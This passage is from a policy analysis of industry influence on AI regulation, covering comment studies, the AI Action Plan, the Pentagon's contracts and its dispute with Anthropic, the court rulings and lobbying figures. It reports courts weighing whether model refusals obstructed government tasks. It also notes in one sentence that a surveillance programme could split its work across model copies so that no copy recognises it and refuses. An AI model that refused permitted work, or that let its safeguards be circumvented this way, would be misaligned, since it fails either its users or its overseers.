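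The fact that an agency cites a comment is poor evidence that the comment had any effect. Alexander Love, in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge such comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy.

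Shapiro found a similar gap for rules with large economic effects in the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. They granted requests for clearer wording more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes significantly less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis drew the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. Many mentions of a developer in an AI rule are therefore not proof of influence or capture, because the agency could easily have been preparing for a lawsuit.

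*Comments that Count* (2026) avoided this problem by counting only citations that accompanied a material change. Du, Huang and colleagues collected more than 6,600 letters on 25 corporate governance rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed and finalised between 2007 and 2023. A language model classified each letter as favouring company managers or not. More than 96 per cent of letters from listed companies favoured managers, compared with 23 per cent from institutional investors and 8 per cent from individuals.

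Letters from listed companies received 69 per cent more citations than letters from academics. They were also followed by more changes in the direction they requested, with a net difference of 0.35 changes per letter, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The pattern persisted when Du and colleagues controlled for the letters' length and sophistication. They infer that the SEC gives weight to who is writing, including whether the writer can afford to challenge a rule in court. Courts struck down SEC rules in 2011, 2023 and 2024. A company's wealth can therefore affect a rule through its legal budget, even if the company makes no campaign contributions.

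Du and colleagues also tested whose interests the changes served. When the SEC cited a company's pro-manager letter in explaining a pro-manager change, the company's shares fell by 0.72 per cent relative to the market over the three days around the final rule. Shares in companies whose letters the SEC did not cite in this way rose by 0.68 per cent. Investors apparently thought that the cited companies had won protection for their managers at shareholders' expense.

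Of the rulemaking studies, this one comes closest to meeting all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions, because governance rules exist largely to protect shareholders and share prices provide a measure of their interest. It remains uncertain whether the companies' letters themselves influenced the rules. The companies' influence was strongest when their letters closely resembled those of trade associations, so no single letter need have been decisive, and private meetings may also have contributed. The share-price test would also fail for AI safety norms, because an accident may mainly harm people who own no shares in the developer. A lax testing duty could therefore raise the developer's share price and still harm the public.

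### Who supplies evidence on AI

Information capture is the law professor Wendy Wagner's term for regulated companies gaining control by submitting more technical material than an agency can assess. It could happen in AI policy because developers know more about their models than officials do. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in federal AI policy. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information, at ten agencies. They discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations from these and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

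Businesses supplied less evidence in their comments than every other type of organisation. A statistical model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

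Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own research more than others did, as food companies had in public health consultations. About half of business comments cited the commenter's own work, but other organisations did so at similar rates. Thirty-eight commenters, including civil society groups, universities and companies, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. However, 64 per cent of businesses' self-cited articles had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

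Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture. This conclusion is reasonable, but a count of citations is an imperfect measure of information. The information officials most need from a developer, such as how often a model fails a safety test or what the test costs, may exist only in the developer's internal records. The developer can give the agency such a figure in a comment without citing anything. A developer may also expect its reputation to make citations unnecessary, or leave the legal argument to its trade association. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did.

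The study does not measure influence, because many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule. Tran and colleagues also point out that the AI industry has a large advantage in other channels, including the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. Evidence on ordinary rulemaking may not apply well to these dockets. An agency that proposes a binding rule must respond to substantive comments or risk a court striking down the rule, but an agency that only asks for information can ignore them without that risk.

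### What experts and news reports can show

Because there are so few finished AI rules to study, researchers have interviewed people who watch the policy process. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024. The interviewees worked mainly in US universities and think tanks, and two were current or former congressional staff. None was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

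| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research and steer its direction | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and admire well-known executives | 7 |
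| Media capture | Companies shape news coverage, which then influences officials | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |

Spending may still matter despite the low count for donations, since companies also pay for lobbyists, events and research grants. The interviews also took place early in the industry's political involvement, and one further interviewee expected donations to become important later. The table counts how many people mentioned a channel, not how much the channel changes policy. A visible channel, such as public argument about competition with China, will get more mentions than a private threat.

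Most of the interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, although many were uneasy about the extent of industry influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. They also disagreed about what the public interest requires. Experts named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, privacy and legal certainty. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who ranks innovation first and someone who ranks harm prevention first could disagree about whether the same lax rule meets Carpenter and Moss's first condition.

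Access without payment is prominent in these interviews. One expert said that elected officials liked to be near "the cool tech CEO", and others described executives with wide personal networks. Carpenter and Moss would count such cultural influence as capture only if companies had deliberately cultivated it and the resulting policy harmed the public. If officials came to admire technology executives on their own, any bad policy that resulted would be the officials' error rather than capture.

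News reports are a second substitute for finished rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had shared among themselves, and 75 were Reuters stories from the periods around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

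They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading the law, such as disregarding or misreading privacy and copyright rules. Forty-nine articles contained a justification for the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. For the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The results also depended heavily on judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and they picked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. In 35 articles their choices did not overlap at all. They settled the differences by discussion,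 which does not show that another team would arrive at the same list.

Birhane and colleagues state that they do not try to quantify the extent of capture. Their list includes acts that need not change any policy, such as sponsoring a conference, and it counts a government's use of the industry's arguments as itself a mechanism of capture. An official who sincerely believes that regulation slows innovation would be coded the same way as one persuaded by a lobbyist. The 249 instances are a useful catalogue of what to investigate, but they do not justify Birhane and colleagues' claim that the public should treat capture as an emergency, because that depends on the extent of capture.

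### Company submissions and the AI Action Plan

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan allows a more direct comparison between what companies asked for and what they got. In February 2025 the administration invited comments on what the plan should contain, and five months later it published the plan, with 30 policy goals. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* compares the plan with the submissions of seven large companies. Rishi Dinesh wrote the paper as a Laidlaw Scholar at Georgetown University, under a student research programme, so it deserves the weight of a careful student project.

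Dinesh found several close matches:

- Amazon and Google asked the federal government to override what they called a patchwork of state AI laws, and the plan proposed to limit federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules.
- Amazon and Anthropic asked for federal support in testing models for national security risks, and the plan included it.
- Meta asked for support for open models, which anyone can download, and the plan endorsed them.
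- OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review for data centres, Meta asked for a nationwide permit for them, and the plan contained both ideas.

Dinesh argues that these similarities cannot be coincidence, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. The argument fails because the Act's comment procedure governs binding rules, and the plan is a statement of policy. Even where the duty applies, officials can consider a comment and reject it, as Love's findings show.

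Prior agreement explains many of the matches between companies' requests and the plan at least as well as influence does. The Trump administration had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, before it asked for comments. Suppose a company makes 20 requests, and the administration already favours 12 of them. A plan based only on the administration's existing views would match those 12, so if the published plan matches 13, the submission can account for only one. Without an estimate of how many requests the administration already favoured, the number of matches provides almost no evidence about influence.

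Specific requests are better evidence than general ones, because two parties are less likely to arrive at the same detail independently. The permits for data centres are therefore the strongest items on the list, although exemptions from environmental review and nationwide permits are existing legal tools that government lawyers would know about. If the companies' suggestions helped, it may have been in the way Hall and Deardorff's model of lobbying predicts, by supplying detail to officials who already wanted faster construction.

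Dinesh similarly infers that Meta probably influenced the part of the plan on open models, because no other company in the comparison prioritized them. But a university, an investor or a member of the White House staff could have made the same case. To isolate Meta's effect, a researcher would have to read the other submissions and establish what officials thought about open models beforehand. The most convincing evidence would be a request that officials opposed before the submission and accepted after it.

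Dinesh's counter-example is export controls on AI chips. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser controls, but the plan called for stronger enforcement. This is weaker evidence of limits on the companies' influence than it appears, because they had objected mainly to how many countries and products the Biden-era rule covered, while the plan dealt with smuggling and other ways around the controls. The Commerce Department had also announced in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, that it would rescind that rule.

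The submissions do not show a simple link between spending and success. Dinesh reports that Meta had spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying since 2020 and Anthropic $1.4 million. Meta got support for open models but no export-control exemption for them, while Anthropic got the testing programme it wanted. The comparison is rough, because the totals cover lobbying on every subject and Anthropic is a much younger company. The plan also adopts no norm by itself. The threat to states' funding would leave their laws in force, although Dinesh describes it as functionally a form of pre-emption.

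### Safety as a substitute for rules, and as a barrier

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that developers can also use safety measures to influence regulation, and they describe two ways this can happen. In the first, a company adopts a protective technology and argues that existing law no longer covers its conduct. For example, it might train a model on artificially generated records and claim that privacy law does not apply because the records describe no real person. In the second, a company promotes its own safety tests and training methods as the answer to public concern, which steers officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

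Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies' published safety policies, and the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House in 2023, were setting the agenda for later regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can be beneficial. The submissions on the Action Plan also fit this argument, since OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the government and Microsoft asked for voluntary, industry-led standards.

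Yew and Judge show how safety claims could weaken oversight, but not how often they do. A voluntary test may also be a good test. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that officials would have adopted a stricter rule without the company's programme, that the stricter rule would have served the public better, and that the company intended to prevent it. The second point is the hardest to show because it requires evidence about which dangerous models the programme and the stricter rule would each have caught. Independent testers could provide some of this evidence by checking whether a developer's own tests miss faults.

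The opposite worry is that established developers will act like Yandle's bootleggers and back strict safety rules to shut out smaller rivals. Wei and colleagues write that most commentators on AI mean this by "regulatory capture". Yet only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of those three experts doubted it. One said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little market position to defend. That argument is much weaker now, given the sums OpenAI has since raised. The other thought regulatory barriers mattered little when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

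The second argument is stronger, but it applies only to some rivals. A testing requirement that costs $20 million would add only 2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run. If the requirement also covered adapted models, it could stop a small company that adapts someone else's model for a few million dollars. Whether it shuts out competitors depends on the size threshold and the exemptions.

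A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a subtler version, in which a large company asks the government to make the company's existing practices compulsory. The company then has no new costs, while its competitors must catch up. Dinesh's paper contains a possible case. Microsoft and Google belong to a coalition that publishes technical standards for tracing the origin of images and other content, and both have recommended that the government make those standards federal rules. They may simply think the standards work. Their recommendation would look more like entry-barrier capture if a cheaper standard protected the public equally well and the companies had lobbied against it.

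Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of the companies and investors who warn that safety rules would entrench the largest developers, since these critics would benefit from having no rules. The warning could still be correct even if the critics have an interest in making it.

Both worries can apply to one proposal. Suppose a national law required every developer to run the tests that the largest developers already run, and overrode state laws that demand more. The law would loosen the rules for large developers in the stricter states and raise costs for small developers everywhere else. Large developers would have reason to lobby for it on both counts, and could truthfully describe it as a new safety requirement.

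## The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed similar contracts, each worth up to $200 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. It later extended its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI to classified networks and declared Anthropic a risk to national security. Agencies seldom explain why they accept one supplier's terms and refuse another's. In this case, Anthropic sued the government and journalists sued for the contracts, so outsiders can see who asked for which clause, and when. The studies of ordinary contracts covered hundreds of companies but could not trace individual negotiations.

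### Four similar contracts

Much of what is public about the contracts' terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, many heavily redacted.

The four developers agreed to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Under all four contracts, the Pentagon could also brief the companies on its missions, threats and plans for adopting AI, and the companies would comment on its AI strategy, give briefings and join simulated crises. Each company therefore had regular access to officials as part of its work, without giving money or hiring lobbyists to get it.

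The companies also had to forecast the risks of future AI models, including their own. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, such forecasts offer little evidence and emphasise speculative dangers that suit the companies.

Anthropic started from a strong position. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the company's history with the government, mostly from undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified work, and in August Anthropic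 announced an agreement to supply all three branches of government.

Throughout that time, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It was otherwise looser than the policy for commercial customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

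In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

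On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The rule did not single out Anthropic, and it left Michael little room to make an exception.

Amodei's case for the two restrictions was partly technical. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Admitting the first point went against the company's interest, so officials had some reason to believe him, and Hegseth apparently did. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. Hegseth added that the department could choose among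 many other vendors, none of whom had raised these concerns or would ever hold a veto over it.

Hegseth then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by then, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the department could not do without a supplier it was threatening to label a risk.

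The next day Michael telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and within a day they had a rough framework for a contract, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Understanding AI. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not accept the demand. By Friday afternoon, the Times reported, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over only a few words about lawful surveillance. At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. OpenAI's deal followed that evening.

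Even then, the talks with Anthropic continued. On 2 March Michael signed a memorandum that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth formally designated the company the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's clauses and Anthropic's

Altman presented his agreement as containing the limits that Anthropic had asked for. The wording differs on almost every point.

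| Issue | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most lawful uses, with two prohibited whatever the law allows | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, read in line with a list of existing laws |
| Data bought from companies | No analysis of bulk data such as location records, card payments and searches | Nothing explicit in the first version; OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans |
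| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy already requires a human; testing before deployment |
| Exceptions | By Michael's account, the department would have to ask Anthropic | None needed for a lawful use |
| Automated decisions | Not among the two restrictions | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | Model refusals, limits on deployment, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances |

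OpenAI's defence rests on enforcement. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that the company relied on layered safeguards and on having its own experts involved in important uses. Anthropic had no comparable means of enforcement. According to Judge Lin, it could neither see the department's prompts nor alter a model after delivery, so it might never have learned of a breach of its policy. Mulligan also argued that existing law covered the worst cases, and said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale.

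Critics answered that the law is weaker than she suggested. Understanding AI points out that every law named in OpenAI's surveillance clause was already in force when the National Security Agency collected the phone records of millions of Americans, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In 2021 The Hill reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought databases of smartphone locations without a warrant, and an internal memorandum showed that the agency did not think it needed one. On this reading, the clause's ban on "unconstrained" surveillance covers only what the government already considers illegal.

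The technical safeguards have gaps too. A surveillance programme could divide its work among many copies of a model, so that no copy would see enough to recognise the programme and refuse. An OpenAI engineer who recognised it could expose it only by disclosing classified information, at considerable legal risk.

The critics have the stronger argument on weapons. US law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a clause that applies only where the rules require human control adds no new limit. This may matter little in practice for now, because the largest models are too slow and need too much computing power to steer a drone. The answer is less clear on surveillance. The later ban on intentional surveillance goes further than the original clause, but its effect depends heavily on what counts as "intentional". In 2013 the director of national intelligence told the Senate that the NSA did not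 collect data on millions of Americans, or at least "not wittingly", three months before Snowden's documents showed that it did.

The released papers support parts of both accounts. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, which fits OpenAI's description of its safeguards. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives OpenAI real power to object. Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its models' refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. Even as drafts, they suggest that the department disliked refusals from OpenAI's models as well as from Anthropic's.

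None of the released papers on Google or xAI contains an oversight section. That shows little about the final terms, because the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in early March that xAI's deal placed few restrictions on military use.

The Pentagon's offer to Anthropic matters as much as its contract with OpenAI. According to The Atlantic, the Pentagon was willing to promise not to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, at first with qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and eventually without them. Talks failed over the analysis of bulk data on Americans. Michael gave a different account, claiming that Anthropic's wording would have stopped his staff from searching LinkedIn.

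If The Atlantic's account is right, Anthropic turned down terms about as strict as those OpenAI accepted, or stricter. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a donation bought OpenAI a concession, unless the concession is in the redacted section.

### The $25 million gift and the leaked memo

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in the second half of 2025. Because they gave it personally, the ban on political giving by federal contractors did not apply. Even if Brockman gave only to encourage government support for AI, as he says, officials could still have treated OpenAI more favorably because of the gift.

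The best-known claim that donations mattered came from Amodei. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, hours after the ban, he listed Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump among the real reasons for the administration's hostility, along with the company's support for AI regulation and its refusal to give up its two restrictions. He also called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". The Information published the memo on 4 March, and he later apologised for it.

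Amodei had negotiated with Michael for almost three months, so he was well informed. But he wrote on the day his company lost its largest government customer to a rival, which gave him a stake in the matter, and he was inferring other people's motives. His apology doesn't show that he was wrong, because he still had strong commercial reasons to repair the relationship.

The Pentagon did not deal only with donors, which counts against the idea that Anthropic lost its business because it gave no money. Anthropic had won its clearance, certification and July 2025 contract without buying favour from Trump and with both restrictions in place. On 4 March, after OpenAI had signed, Michael was still trying to close a deal with the company.

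This does not exclude a narrower role for money. OpenAI's gift may have helped it to a quick agreement, or a company with a donor at the top might have escaped with a lost contract instead of a government-wide ban. The second possibility would make donations a kind of insurance. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Suppose that exclusion would cost a developer $2.5 billion. A $25 million gift would then break even if it lowered the probability of exclusion by one percentage point:

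0.01 × $2.5 billion = $25 million

The real threshold is higher, because only part of the lost revenue would have been profit. Brockman is also unlikely to have reasoned this way in 2025. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, no government had used such a designation against an American company at that point. Executives who have watched the dispute could reason this way now.

### Four suppliers and five explanations

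The other two developers had also given money. Musk spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars to help elect Trump in 2024, and Google gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

| Developer | Money for Trump | Terms accepted | Public criticism of the Pentagon's terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None, by Amodei's account | All lawful uses except two | An essay, a newspaper interview and a public refusal | Government-wide ban and supply chain designation |
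| OpenAI | $25 million from Brockman and his wife | "All lawful purposes", with qualified limits | Stated similar limits but praised the department | Classified contract announced on 27 February |
| Google | $1 million from the company | Contract text not released | None, according to Hegseth | Classified contract |
| xAI | More than $250 million from Musk | Few restrictions | None, according to Hegseth | Classified contract |

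The donations column fits the outcomes perfectly, and so do the columns for terms and criticism. Let D be 1 if a developer or its leaders gave money for Trump, T be 1 if it accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Q be 1 if it avoided a public fight over them. A simple model of whether the developer kept its business is

outcome = b₁D + b₂T + b₃Q

All three variables equal 1 for OpenAI, Google and xAI, and 0 for Anthropic. The data therefore determine only the sum b₁ + b₂ + b₃, which must equal 1. The model would fit equally well if donations explained everything (b₁ = 1) or nothing (b₁ = 0).

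An irrelevant trait could also separate Anthropic from the other three companies by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each company had the trait, this would happen in 2 of the 16 possible patterns, so someone who checked eight such traits would expect to find one match. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need a donor that refused the clause or a non-donor that accepted it, and these four companies include neither.

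The sequence of events is more informative than the final result because it shows what changed between Anthropic's success in July 2025 and its exclusion in February 2026.

Anthropic's lack of donations to Trump did not change, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon turned against the company. The size of the gifts doesn't match the outcomes either. Google gave $1 million and Musk gave $250 million, and Google and Musk's xAI later reached the same kind of agreement. Musk also quarrelled publicly with Trump in June 2025, a month before xAI won its first contract. OpenAI's president did become one of Trump's largest donors in the months when the Pentagon was tightening its demands. The timing is suggestive, but Hegseth's January rule applied to every supplier, including donors.

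Amodei met with Hegseth but did not get the terms he wanted, and Mulligan's connections are a weak explanation for OpenAI's success. She managed the public response to the Snowden leaks in the Obama administration, and most of the officials she had ties to had left by the time Trump returned.

Ideology may explain how harshly Trump and Hegseth reacted, but not why the dispute began. Trump's "radical left" remark and Hegseth's attack on "Silicon Valley ideology" came only after Anthropic had refused the clause. The administration had signed with the company in 2025 even though Anthropic had promoted AI safety for years.

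**Bargaining power.** Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors, and Michael called Altman the following day, which is direct evidence that the Pentagon used the availability of other vendors as leverage. But the Pentagon could not replace Claude quickly. It allowed itself six months to phase out Anthropic's models, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used them during the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Hegseth also threatened to compel supply under the Defense Production Act, which suggests that he did not consider other companies' models full substitutes.

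The simplest explanation for who got the contracts is how each developer responded to the Pentagon's terms, and it does not depend on donations. The three developers that reached classified agreements either accepted the terms or, in Google's case, raised no objection that Hegseth knew of. The one that refused did not get an agreement. This does not explain why that developer was also punished, since the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

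The lost contract and the punishment therefore probably have different causes. Differences in terms and the presence of rivals explain the lost contract well. Anger at Anthropic's public stance is a more likely cause of the ban and the designation, though it does not fit neatly under any of the five explanations. The courts have disagreed about the role of that anger.

### Two courts, two readings of the motive

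Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and neither case was about donations.

On 27 August Judge Lin struck down Hegseth's designation under Section 3252, a procurement law, along with his ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. To win that claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still have defeated the claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

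Several pieces of evidence persuaded Lin. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Hegseth raised the possibility of a designation only after the dispute had become public, and he announced it a day after Amodei's public refusal. The government also argued that it was concerned Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the clause on 27 February. That weakens the claim that the terms alone caused the designation.

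She also found the security reasoning weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government dropped that claim in the litigation after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it.

The Pentagon's supporters think the judge gave too little weight to the military's position. The America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Joel Thayer also filed a brief on the Pentagon's side in the second case.

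That second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, tied the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

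The two courts differed partly because they weighed similar facts differently. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Lin had also considered refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency suspected malice. She treated the refusals as a configuration problem, while the majority saw them as evidence that a supplier's values could interfere with a mission.

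Lin and the appeals court majority also disagreed about how far to defer to the executive. Lin held that national security does not excuse a court from examining the government's motives, while the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology is a job for the president and the defence secretary. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, had already questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, dissented.

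Donations play no part in Lin's account of the facts or her reasoning about motive. She comes closest when she summarises Amodei's leaked memo, in which he complained that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. She did not treat the memo as a reason for the designation, because nothing suggested that officials had seen it by 3 March. Neither Stanciuc nor Reuters reports any argument about donations in the appeals case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its filings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes Anthropic's retaliation claim as concerning the company's safety limits.

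This silence is only weak evidence that money played no role. The government compiled the administrative record, and officials who favoured a donor would be unlikely to write it down. Anthropic also had little reason to argue that money mattered, since it had much better evidence that officials resented its public statements. The emails between Amodei and Michael are stronger evidence. Lin describes months of respectful, detailed argument over wording, as one would expect if both negotiators believed the wording would decide the matter.

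### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the 2018 Act, even though Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

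In California, the government had appealed an earlier order by Lin that blocked the measures from March. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the appeals ruling is the more important change in the law. It allows a defence secretary to treat a supplier's refusal of a contract term as part of a national security risk. The surviving designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Any developer negotiating a usage restriction with the Pentagon now risks exclusion as well as the loss of one contract.

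Winning in court would not put Anthropic's two restrictions into a contract. Lin's ruling protects the company from retaliation but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Hegseth's memorandum directs officials to insist on "any lawful use" from any supplier. Amodei argued in February that setting limits on domestic surveillance was ultimately Congress's job.

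## AI safety bills and the companies that lobbied on them

Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so anyone can see which words changed. Companies put their requests in letters, and a bill's author sometimes explains why the text changed. If a company asked for a specific change beforehand and the bill's author credits the request, the company influenced the text. If a change merely suits a company, legislators may have had their own reasons for making it.

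### What the companies spent

Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The table gives totals in millions of dollars. Most come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* or, for 2026, its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but it takes its figures from the official filings. Anthropic's annual figures are sums of the quarterly reports in the LegiList database. The 2024 figures for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI are approximations calculated from the percentage changes Issue One reports.

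| Company | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.3 | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 14.8 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

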